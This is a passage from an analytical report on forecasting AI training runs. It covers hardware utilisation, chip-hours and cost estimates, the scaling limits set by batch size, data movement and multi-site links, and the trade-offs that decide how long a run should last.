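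| Beam, context of 512,000 tokens | GB300s | BF16 | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, Megatron Core (2026) | 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 37% |
| Deep Ignorance models (2025) | 128 H100s | BF16 | 56% reported, probably about 41% |
| Neurograf, 560 million to 6 billion parameters (2026) | 4 H100s | BF16 | 42–52% |

The benchmark figure comes from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which tested NVIDIA's training software on the DeepSeek-V3 architecture. The software reached 368e12 FLOP/s per H100, similar to what DeepSeek's own run achieved on H800s. The test forced an even distribution of tokens among the experts, so the figure leaves out the waiting that uneven routing causes in a real run.

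Beam's long-context figures understate how much arithmetic the chips did. Reflection's count omits the attention term, which grows with context length, so the 7.7% figure at 512,000 tokens may leave out a great deal of necessary arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 405B, MFU fell only to 38% at a context of 131,072 tokens.

Few developers publish the utilisation of their largest recent runs. Beam is a useful case because its report is unusually detailed, but the company was training its first open model on new hardware, and other developers may achieve much higher utilisation.

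### Why newer chips can have lower utilisation

Beam's MFU was half that of Llama 3.1 405B, but each of its chips did more useful arithmetic per second. Reflection took the GB300's peak as 2,250e12 FLOP/s, so at 21% MFU each chip delivered about 470e12 FLOP/s, compared with 400e12 for each of Meta's H100s on the larger cluster. At the average MFU of 18%, a GB300 delivered about as much as an H100.

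Utilisation falls when a new chip speeds up arithmetic more than everything else. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, and the arithmetic would take 40 of those at peak speed, so MFU is 40%. A new chip does the arithmetic 2.5 times as fast but the rest only 1.5 times as fast. This cuts the 40 milliseconds to 16 and the other 60 to 40, so the step takes 56 milliseconds. Training is 1.8 times as fast, but MFU drops to 16/56, or 29%.

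Limited network bandwidth probably reduced the share of peak that Beam's run achieved. Reflection's GB300s had the same 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per GPU as Meta's H100s, but more than twice the peak throughput. The GB300's larger groups of closely connected chips make up for some of that. The hardware can't explain the whole gap between Beam and Llama 3.1 405B, because Llama is dense and Beam sends tokens between experts.

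Newer chips don't always have lower utilisation, however. In the Megatron Core tests, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,048e12 FLOP/s on each GB200 and 1,233e12 on each GB300. These are 42% and 49% of the BF16 peak, compared with 37% on the H100, and the newer systems processed about three times as many tokens per chip. The software had been extensively tuned for these chips, and the tests excluded routing imbalance and the failures that occur over weeks of training. The results still suggest that much of Beam's shortfall wasn't inherent in the GB300.

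Changing the number format has a similar effect, as the FP4 measurements described earlier showed. When the run on 6,144 GPUs monitored with OFU switched from mixed formats to BF16 alone, throughput stayed roughly the same, but the reported MFU rose because the peak in the formula was lower.

### Ranges to assume

The ranges below are judgements based on these cases. Each is a share of the dense BF16 peak, even if the run uses FP8. All rows except the last apply to steady training.

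| Situation | Utilisation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model with under 200 million parameters | 10–20% | Neurograf's smallest model |
| Dense model with over 500 million parameters, a few H100s | 40–50% | Neurograf |
| Large dense model, thousands of H100s | 35–45% | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Large mixture-of-experts model, H100s or H800s | 30–40% | DeepSeek-V3 and the Megatron Core test |
| Large mixture-of-experts model, GB200s or GB300s | 20–45% | Beam and the Megatron Core tests |
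| Stages with very long contexts | 8–38% | Beam and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Reinforcement learning, all chips included | 5–20% | Denain and Wu's assumption |

To cover a whole run, the forecaster should multiply the steady figure by about 0.9 for an experienced team on a reliable cluster, or by 0.75 or less for a new one. The result can be very uncertain. For example, training a mixture-of-experts model on 1,000 GB300s for 30 days could use from about 1.0e24 to 2.6e24 FLOP.

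The Hitchhiker's Guide recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%, which is a reasonable target for an engineer training a dense model. But a forecaster who assumes every run meets it will overestimate the utilization of many runs.

### Checking a claimed figure

If a developer publishes its token count and chip-hours, anyone can recalculate the MFU. O'Brien and colleagues report 558e12 FLOP/s on each of 128 H100s, or 56% of peak, which would be unusually high for an MFU. They also report using 15,632 chip-hours to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. At the stated speed, the chips would have performed 3.1e22 FLOP, or 8.3 per parameter per token. Training the model requires only about 6. The settings list checkpointing as enabled, which here most likely means recomputing the forward pass, and that would add another 2. The 56% is therefore probably an HFU. By the 6ND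 rule, the MFU was about 41%, close to the 42% that Rotaru measured for a model of similar size.

An MFU above 80% on H100s is suspect because it exceeds the best measured rate for matrix multiplication alone. The figure may come from a monitoring program, or someone may have calculated it using the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of the active ones. It can be legitimate, though, if the run used FP8 and the developer divided by the BF16 peak.

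A figure near 20% for a large dense model on H100s may mean that someone divided by the sparse peak. Llama 3.1 405B's 400e12 FLOP/s is 40% of the dense rating but 20% of the sparse one. Smaller differences in the peak matter too. Reflection used 2,250e12 FLOP/s as the peak for its chips, but other sources rate the GB300 at 2,500e12. Multiplying Beam's 21% by the higher rating would overstate its speed by 11%.

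## Converting operations into days and dollars

Dividing an operation count by the chips' actual throughput gives the length of a training run, and multiplying the chip-hours by a price gives its cost. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to check the first calculation against the model's training run.

### Reconstructing Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* reports that it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 2,048 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is 16,384 H100s.

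6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), states the same budget. At 40% utilisation the run would take 68 days, or 26.6 million chip-hours:

3.8e25 ÷ (16,384 × 989e12 × 0.40) ≈ 5.9e6 seconds ≈ 68 days

The model card from Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours, which implies a lower utilisation:

3.8e25 ÷ (30.84e6 × 3,600 × 989e12) ≈ 35%

The card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours, but that includes the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Using that total for the largest model would give 27%.

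Meta measured 38–43% during steady training, so the 35% needs an explanation. The gap between the two chip-hour figures is about 4.2 million, and several things could fill it:

| Possible cause | Additional H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Interruptions (less than 10% of the time) | up to 3.0 million |
| Attention at a context of 8,192 tokens | 1.1–2.4 million |
| Extra attention in the long-context stage | up to 1.7 million |
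| Fine-tuning, if the card includes it | unknown |

The list includes attention because 6ND omits it, while Meta's throughput figures probably count it. If they didn't, Meta's reported utilisation would have fallen much further at a context of 131,072 tokens. An NVIDIA benchmarking guide uses 2.17e16 FLOP for each 8,192-token sequence of this model, 9% more than 6ND gives. The full attention term explains nearly all of the difference.

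The long-context stage covered about 800 billion tokens. The 1.7 million-hour figure assumes the longest context throughout, but Meta lengthened it in six steps, so the true figure is lower. Even so, the upper figures in the table add up to well over 4.2 million, which makes the gap unsurprising. Nobody outside Meta can say how much each cause contributed.

The hours reported for the smaller models are harder to explain. At 15 trillion tokens each, they imply a utilisation of only 25% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion one. Either those runs were much less efficient, or the reported hours include more than one clean pretraining run, in which case the 405B figure could too.

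Chip-hours alone also don't determine the number of days. On 16,384 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours take 78 days, but Meta ran part of the training on 8,192 chips. If the smaller cluster processed a third of the tokens, the arithmetic alone would have taken about 86 days, for almost the same number of chip-hours.

An engineer who can run a short trial can estimate training time without counting operations. The formula in NVIDIA's guide is the total number of tokens divided by the measured tokens per second, then by 86,400 to get days. Meta's larger cluster processed about 2.7 million tokens per second by the 6ND rule, or one batch of 16 million tokens every six seconds. The whole dataset is roughly a million such batches.

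### Planning a run of 1e27 FLOP

A run of 1e27 FLOP needs about 26 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. At the same overall utilisation of 35%, it would take:

1e27 ÷ (989e12 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 800 million H100-hours

That would take 334 days on 100,000 H100s, or 22 days on 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's current estimate of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Both use the same number of chip-hours, provided utilisation doesn't fall on the larger cluster.

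The next table changes one thing at a time, starting from 100,000 H100s:

| Change to the plan | Days | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 334 | 800 |
| Utilisation of 45% | 260 | 620 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 585 | 1,400 |
| 50,000 chips | 669 | 800 |
| 1.5 million chips | 22 | 800 |
| GB300s at the same utilisation | 132 | 800 (in H100-equivalents) |
| Added reinforcement learning, another 1e27 FLOP at 35% | 669 | 1,600 |
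| The same reinforcement learning at 10% | 1,500 | 3,600 |

An error in any input causes a proportional error in the estimate, so the least certain input matters most. The number of chips has the largest effect on how many days the run takes but doesn't change the chip-hours, while utilisation affects both. The last row has the largest effect on cost, because a reinforcement-learning stage with as many operations as pretraining could occupy the chips for three and a half times as long. A developer who assumed the pretraining utilisation for both stages would then budget less than half the chip-hours needed for the whole job.

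### Three ways to price the run

The simplest way to estimate a run's cost is to multiply its chip-hours by a rental rate. Large developers negotiate their rates privately, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has enough information for a rough estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That works out to $1.70 to $2.00 per H100-equivalent per hour, depending on how steadily capacity grew. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% in 2026. If OpenAI's rate rose with the market, it would now be about $2.30 to $2.60, and the 1e27 run would cost $1.8 to $2.1 billion.

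Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the full amount by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives an upper limit of $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour. This is too high because it leaves out the capacity at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI thinks the price may also include a large premium. At $5.70 an hour, the run would cost $4.6 billion.

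A company that owns its chips needs a different method. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, spread the purchase cost over the chips' life and count only the value lost during the run:

1. They multiply the price of a bare chip by about 1.64 for the rest of the server, then by 1.23 for the network between servers.
2. They reduce this value by about 28% for each year between the chip's release and the start of training, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar.
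3. They multiply the remaining value by 0.32 and by the chip-hours divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year.
4. They add the cost of electricity, which averaged 9% of the total across the models they studied.

This estimate assumes that a new H100 costs $25,000, and every result below scales in proportion to that price. With its share of the server and network, each GPU costs about $50,000. This hardware loses $1.84 of value per hour, and electricity brings the hourly cost to $2.02, so the run costs $1.6 billion.

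The third method counts the full purchase price. At $50,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $5 billion. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents would cost about half as much per unit, or about $38 billion in total, because the Blackwell generation roughly doubled performance per dollar.

| Method | 100,000 new H100s, 334 days | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 22 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | $1.8–2.1 billion | $1.8–2.1 billion |
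| Purchase cost spread over the chips' life, plus electricity | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Full purchase | $5 billion | $38 billion |

Renting costs more than the purchase cost spread over time because the provider also has to pay for the building and its staff, cover idle time and make a profit. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental rates were about twice as high on average as those based on purchase cost. They expect public rental rates to overstate what large developers pay, since most own their chips or have private agreements. The gap is smaller in the H100 column because the rental rate comes from a fleet that was mostly Blackwell by the end of 2025, while the purchase price is for the older and less economical H100.

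Buying the chips outright costs the most because the buyer still has them after the run. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the hardware value used up in training plus electricity. A shorter run on more chips widens this difference. In the table, the purchase price is about three times the value used up for the smaller cluster and nearly 50 times for the larger one.

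The rental cost is the relevant figure for a company without chips, and the value the chips will lose is the relevant one for an owner deciding whether a model is worth training. The purchase price shows how much money a newcomer has to raise. It also shows that someone must already have the capacity to rent out, which an hourly rate can hide. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was only slightly larger than the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the 22-day plan.

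The spread-cost method depends heavily on its depreciation rate. For an H100 four years after its release, the formula gives only $0.51 per hour before electricity. But GPU-hour prices rose in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a steady fall in the value of old chips. When chips are scarce, an owner who trains on old H100s gives up more in rental income than the formula's estimate.

These figures don't cover the whole cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring total compute to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For four models they studied in detail, including GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost.

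### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), based on 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. They calculated each run's cost by spreading the purchase cost of the hardware over its useful life. When they used rental prices instead, they found 2.5-fold growth a year. Extending the trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that a frontier run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

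Epoch AI's dashboard now lists 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs. Its other trends imply a similar rate, since dividing fivefold growth in training compute by a 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar gives 3.4. The older figure of 2.4 covers a different set of models, so the gap between the two isn't evidence that cost growth accelerated. The newer figure is the better choice for planning current runs. Over three years, costs grow 14-fold at the older rate and 43-fold at the newer one.

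### Why doubling the chips stops halving the time

The updates in a training run have to happen in order because each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Extra chips can therefore only help with the current update, either by processing a larger batch or by dividing the same batch into smaller pieces.

Larger batches help because the gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the gradient for all the text. Averaging over more tokens makes the estimate more accurate, so the software can take a larger step and needs fewer of them. Once the estimate is accurate enough, more tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

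**progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)**

The noise scale, also called the critical batch size, is the batch at which an update achieves half of the maximum. The table assumes a noise scale of 16 million tokens and a number of chips that grows with the batch:

| Batch (million tokens) | Chips | Training time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1× | 100% | 100% |
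| 8 | 2× | 60% | 120% |
| 16 | 4× | 40% | 160% |
| 32 | 8× | 30% | 240% |
| 64 | 16× | 25% | 400% |

The first doubling removes 40% of the time and the last only a sixth. No number of chips could bring it below 20%.

The critical batch size grows as the loss falls, so a developer can use larger batches later in a run. Meta started Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 4 million tokens for stability, moved to 8 million early on, and doubled again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Larger models reach a lower loss, so they can also use larger batches, but estimates of how much larger differ. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, which they derive from Hoffmann and colleagues' results. DeepSeek reported growth close to the cube root of compute in 2024, though from models trained on more tokens than Hoffmann and colleagues'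 ratio recommends.

If batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, Meta's 16 million tokens per update would rise to about 28 million for the 1e27 plan. With as many tokens per parameter as Llama 3.1 405B, the model would have 2.1 trillion parameters and need 2.9 million updates on 80 trillion tokens. That allows ten seconds per update in the 334-day plan and two thirds of a second in the 22-day plan. Llama 3.1 405B, a fifth the size, took about six seconds per update.

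### The limits of moving data

Once the batch is as large as is useful, splitting it across more chips leaves each chip with less arithmetic per byte moved, until data movement becomes the bottleneck.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find how large a training run can get before utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For a given amount of training compute, the simulator calculates the model's shape and batch size, then tries every way of dividing the work among chips to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. For H100s in ordinary eight-GPU servers, the limit was 2e28 FLOP for dense models and 7e28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models.

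| H100 hardware | Dense limit (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard servers and network | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| All chips linked as fast as within a server | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| Both improvements | 5e31 | 1e32 |

Beyond the limit, adding chips still shortens the run, but by less. When link capacity is the constraint, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the cluster then cuts the time to around 60% of the original instead of 50%, and the run uses about a fifth to a quarter more chip-hours.

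A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before any calculation or message finishes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix product and its accompanying communication. A model with 100 layers, each with two products in the forward pass and two rounds of work in the backward pass, needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per update, so a three-month run can make about 2.2 billion updates. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible dense run is about 2e31 FLOP, regardless of how many chips are used.

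The paper stresses that these thresholds are rough. It assumes that chips never fail, never need to recompute anything and receive an even share of tokens, all of which makes the limits too high. But its assumption about batch size is cautious. With DeepSeek's faster batch-size growth, the dense limit rises from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP, a far larger change than any hardware improvement in the table produces. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives the same limits of 2e28 and 2e31 and also names larger batches as a possible way past them.

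The limits also assume a three-month run. In the paper's simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available, because a shorter run needs more chips and has time for fewer updates. Cutting three months to 22 days would lower the dense limit from 2e28 to about 1.2e27 FLOP. The 22-day plan is therefore close to the point where the assumed 35% would start to fall, at least on H100s in standard servers, while the 334-day plan is far from that point. Colossus 2's newer chips sit in larger groups with fast links, which should raise the limit.

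### Training across several sites

A developer can also run out of chips at one location. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but only about 500,000 of them were on Amazon's large campus in Indiana. In 2026 Anthropic added Colossus 1, in Tennessee. It would have to connect distant sites to use most of its chips in one run. That is a reason to train across sites, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has done so.

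Individual data centres are also growing, which makes the problem less urgent. Completing a 1e28 FLOP run in 90 days at 35% utilisation would take 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have that many by January 2028.

The distance between sites rules out some ways of dividing the work. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Splitting each matrix between two sites that far apart would require around four exchanges per layer. For a model with nearly 200 layers, the delays alone would add almost four seconds to every update, but the 22-day plan allows less than one second.

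Data parallelism works much better over slow connections because the sites need to combine their gradients only once per update. Meta used it across the slowest parts of its network even within one building. Its cluster consisted of groups of 3,072 GPUs, and the network between groups had only a seventh of the capacity required for every GPU to communicate at full speed.

To train the 2.1-trillion-parameter model across two sites, each site would have to send 4.2 terabytes of 16-bit gradients per update. The 334-day plan would need a connection of about 3.4 terabits per second in each direction, and the 22-day plan would need about 50 terabits per second. The network links of only 126 H100s have that much combined bandwidth, but this connection would have to run between cities, and any interruption would stop both sites.

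Asynchronous training relaxes this requirement. Lockwood's *LLM training at scale* describes it as a nascent technique in which the copies of the model don't stay continuously synchronised, so some can carry on when others fail. If the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, the 22-day plan would need an average of 0.5 terabits per second instead of 50. But each site would then work from parameters that don't include the other's latest progress. If that makes the updates less useful, the run needs more of them, and a utilisation figure wouldn't show the loss because the chips would be just as busy.

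The compute that several sites could supply together depends mainly on electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated that a network of US data centres could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts by 2030, enough for training runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP if the connections between sites were fast enough. A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Most of the multi-site range is above 2e28 FLOP, the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect dense training on standard H100 servers to lose efficiency. A developer would therefore need larger batches or faster networks as well as more power.

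## Deciding how long a run should last

A run of 1e27 FLOP can take 334 days or 22 days, depending on how many chips the developer has. A longer run gets more arithmetic out of each chip, but for a given release date it has to start earlier, with older chips and older training methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used this trade-off to estimate how long a run can usefully last.

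### The basic calculation

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) had already solved a version of the problem by working out when a long calculation would finish sooner if its owner waited to buy a faster computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer then finishes soonest if its owner waits a year, buys a new machine and runs it for 26 months, which saves about three months. A job that would take less than 26 months on today's computer should start at once.

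Sevilla and colleagues fix the finishing date instead of the size of the job. A developer with a fixed budget buys chips at time S and must finish by a deadline T. Hardware price-performance, the FLOP/s each dollar buys, starts at H and grows at a continuous rate g:

**compute by the deadline = budget × H × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

A later start makes the exponential larger and the remaining time, T − S, smaller. Differentiating with respect to S gives:

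budget × H × e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best length depends only on how fast hardware improves, not on the budget or the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.281 a year and the best length 3.55 years.

In a five-year run, a developer who starts a month later loses 1.7% of the time but gets chips that are 2.3% better, so the developer should wait. In a one-year run, that month is 8.3% of the time, which outweighs the gain from better chips. The two effects balance at 3.55 years.

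Training methods improve as well, so the same result takes fewer operations each year. Sevilla and colleagues took their rate from research on image models, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is ln 44 ÷ 7, or about 0.541 a year. If the developer has to settle on a method when the run starts, this rate adds to the hardware rate:

1 ÷ (0.281 + 0.541) ≈ 1.22 years

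### Growing budgets and chips added during a run

Spending on training runs was growing by a factor of 2.8 a year (a continuous rate of 1.03), much faster than hardware was improving. This gives a developer who must buy every chip at the start of a run another reason to start later, which shortens the best run length to 9.1 months, or 6.5 months with algorithmic progress included.

Developers can often add chips during a run. The Allen Institute for AI trained the 32-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* (2025) on 512 H100s for 9.5 days and then on 1,024 for another 35 days. Meta doubled its cluster while training Llama 3.1 405B. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes moving a production run to a different cluster, which shifted one of the monitoring curves but had no material effect on training quality.

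A developer that can add chips during a run doesn't need to delay the start to benefit from a bigger budget. It can start with the money it has and buy more chips as money comes in. Rising budgets then no longer affect the best run length, which returns to 3.55 years when only hardware improvements are considered.

In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case that combines chips added during the run with algorithmic progress. The developer can buy new chips at any time but has to keep the training method it started with. If h, a and b are the growth rates of hardware, algorithms and budgets, the best length L solves this equation:

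(1 + a/(h + b)) × h × L + (a × b)/(h + b)² × (e^((h + b)L) − 1) = 1

The equation has no algebraic solution, but it can be solved by trying values of L. At L = 0.85 years, the left side is 0.337 + 0.664 = 1.001, which confirms the published answer of 10.2 months. This is shorter than the 14.6 months for hardware and algorithms alone. More than half of the money is spent on chips bought during the run, and all of those chips have to use an ageing method.

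| What improves over time | Chips added during the run | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | no | 3.55 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | no | 1.22 years |
| Hardware and budgets | no | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | no | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets | yes | 3.55 years |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | yes | 10.2 months |

The summary of *The longest training run* still gives a limit of "less than 3 months" for developers who can't upgrade their hardware. The correct limit is 6.5 months. The lower figure comes from an error that the authors corrected in 2023.

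### The limit with newer growth rates

Epoch AI later recalculated the case with hardware and algorithms. It estimated that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of compute by 3 each year (2 to 6) and that price-performance grows 1.35-fold (1.25 to 1.47). The formula needs continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of these multiples:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.099 + 0.300) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

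Using the yearly gains of 200% and 35% directly, an easy mistake, would give 5.1 months.

Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and nearly all of the width comes from uncertainty about algorithms. Raising only the algorithmic rate from 2 to 6 shortens the estimate from 12.1 to 5.7 months, while going through the full range for hardware shortens it only from 9.1 to 8.1. The upper end of 14.2 months is a little odd, because even the slowest rates for both give 13.1. A lower bound of about 1.7 for algorithms, rounded to 2, would explain the difference.

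Epoch AI left out rising budgets because developers can add new chips during a run. But according to the equation from May 2026, budgets still matter when algorithms are also improving. That equation gives 6.4 to 6.9 months, using Epoch AI's newer rates and assuming budgets grow 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, like the training costs discussed earlier. The 8.6-month figure may therefore be too long for a developer that keeps its method fixed.

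Frontier runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (1.3 to 1.5). If this trend continues, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Most of that range also comes from uncertainty about the limit. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, runs would reach 6.1 months around May 2026 and 14.2 months around November 2028. With a limit of 6.4 to 6.9 months, they would reach it between July and September 2026.

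### How much a different length costs

Sevilla and colleagues expect competition to enforce the limit, because a developer that trains for much longer or shorter than the optimum ends up with a weaker model. The next table shows how strong this pressure is according to the formula, assuming a best length of 8.6 months and a fixed budget and deadline. Effective compute means FLOP adjusted for the quality of the training method.

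| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 2 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer that trains for 6 or 12 months loses only 6%, which its rivals would hardly notice. So 8.6 months isn't a sharp limit, and a few year-long frontier runs wouldn't refute the model. The pressure to shorten runs becomes strong only well beyond a year.

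### Comparing the model with past runs

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the model on actual runs. It came from a spring 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and a group of Harvard students. The post started with 746 training runs but used only 95 for most of the analysis, mainly because the others had no recorded length. The longest run took six months, in 2019. With the post's estimate of algorithmic progress, the model's limits were 42.6, 10.0, 9.1 and 5.4 months, so that run exceeded only the shortest limit. It would not have exceeded the original value of that limit, 6.5 months.

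The evidence on how developers choose a run's length fits the model less well. The average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved its price-performance. If developers were trading length against better hardware, the longer runs in any given year should have used worse hardware than the shorter ones. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs in the data. People from EleutherAI also told the students that hardware and software progress is too hard to predict for researchers to plan around.

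In the post, the students charged each run the full purchase price of its chips and calculated its FLOP from its length, so FLOP per dollar rises with length almost automatically. Their finding that longer runs got far more FLOP per dollar is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that developers could have gained by training for longer. The model also predicts that runs far below the limit would gain from being longer.

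They also object that new chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't bring better hardware. This is true, but in Epoch AI's newer calculation hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the combined growth rate. Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps, though probably smaller and more frequent ones.

The students are more than 95% confident that the model doesn't describe how researchers have chosen run lengths, but they still find its upper limits plausible. Their view seems right. A developer that also cares about an early release will choose a run shorter than the limit, so short runs don't refute the limits. Short runs are also only weak evidence for the limits, because many other explanations predict them. Most of the data also come from small models. Even the students' subset of larger runs starts at 1e20 FLOP, a few millionths of the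 compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Renting chips and racing to release

The formula assigns the full price of the chips to one run, but an owner can use the chips for something else afterwards, and a renter pays only for the hours it needs. If prices are falling, both save money by starting as late as possible on as many chips as possible. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't apply to a renter who needs only a small part of the available capacity. The model fits the largest runs better because nobody can rent a million chips for a few weeks on demand. Rental prices also rose in 2026, which removes much of the reason to wait.

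A race to release a model first also favours shorter runs. *Simulations* (2012) describes a contest between a group that starts a calculation now and one that waits for a faster computer. It uses a version of Moore's law in which computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2.17 years. The group that waits can win only if the calculation would take longer than 2.17 years on the first group's machine. With Epoch AI's newer rates of progress for AI, the threshold is 8.6 months, so a developer can't overtake a rival's three-month run by waiting for better chips and methods unless it also has more money or progress suddenly speeds up.

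Both objections point towards shorter runs, so they leave the upper limit standing while making it less useful for predicting what developers will do.

### Reusing models and training in stages

Reusing an earlier model is a more serious problem for the upper limit, because it lets a developer benefit from new methods without starting again. For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on 6.3 trillion tokens, then trained further from the saved checkpoint on another 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code.

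The Swiss model Apertus gives an idea of how much compute developers can save by continuing from an earlier checkpoint. *Apertus* (2025) reports that pretraining the original 70-billion-parameter version took around 6 million GPU-hours. The developers later trained version 1.5 from an existing checkpoint, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.5 million GPU-hours for the main continued-pretraining stages at that size. The total time spent training such a family of models could be well above 8.6 months, even if no single stage came close to that length.

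A developer can keep a partly trained system after changing the data or the learning rate, but a new architecture may require a fresh start. OpenAI kept changing the design of its system for the video game Dota 2 while training it. When it repeated the training with the final design, the new version needed 20% as much training to win 98% of games against the original. The model's limit therefore applies to how long a developer should keep a fixed method, and less to the total training time of a system that changes along the way.

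Later stages also take up a larger share of the days than of the chip-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 A100s, less than a day of long-context training, 7 days of mid-training and around 10 days of post-training. Pretraining used 93% of the chip-hours but 56% of the days. A planner who applies the limit to pretraining alone will underestimate how old the method will be at release.

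### Reported durations in 2025 and 2026

Published runs from these two years are much shorter than the limit. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes the largest of them by number of chips, which pretrained a 560-billion-parameter model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days.

| Run | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | tens of thousands of accelerators | pretraining within 30 days |
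| Apertus, 70 billion parameters (2025) | 4,096 GH200s | about 90 days of pretraining, estimated |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) | 512, then 1,024 H100s | about 47 days of pretraining, 56 in total |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | up to 512 A100s | about 23 days of pretraining, 41 in total |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 days of pretraining |

The Apertus figure is what its developers consider realistic once the system is working, including overheads. On 4,096 chips, 6 million GPU-hours would take 61 days, so they allowed nearly 50% more time. The Olmo 3 total also leaves out work done after the release, when the institute continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1.

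On Epoch AI's trend, the training run for a frontier model released in May 2026 would have taken about six months. None of the runs in the table lasted that long, but most are far smaller than frontier runs, whose developers rarely publish durations. According to the personal blog alby13 (2026), Elon Musk gave a figure of about two months for pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model at Colossus 2. This account is secondhand and covers only pretraining, but if it is accurate, at least one of the largest runs of 2026 is well below the trend.

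### Choosing a duration

Planning back from the release date makes more sense than aiming for 8.6 months. The longest possible pretraining run is the time left before release after subtracting post-training, testing and breakdowns. The shortest possible run depends on the number of chips and on how far the batch size can grow before extra chips stop helping. Between these limits, a shorter run is usually better if the chips are available, because the model comes out sooner and the developer can correct a bad decision earlier.

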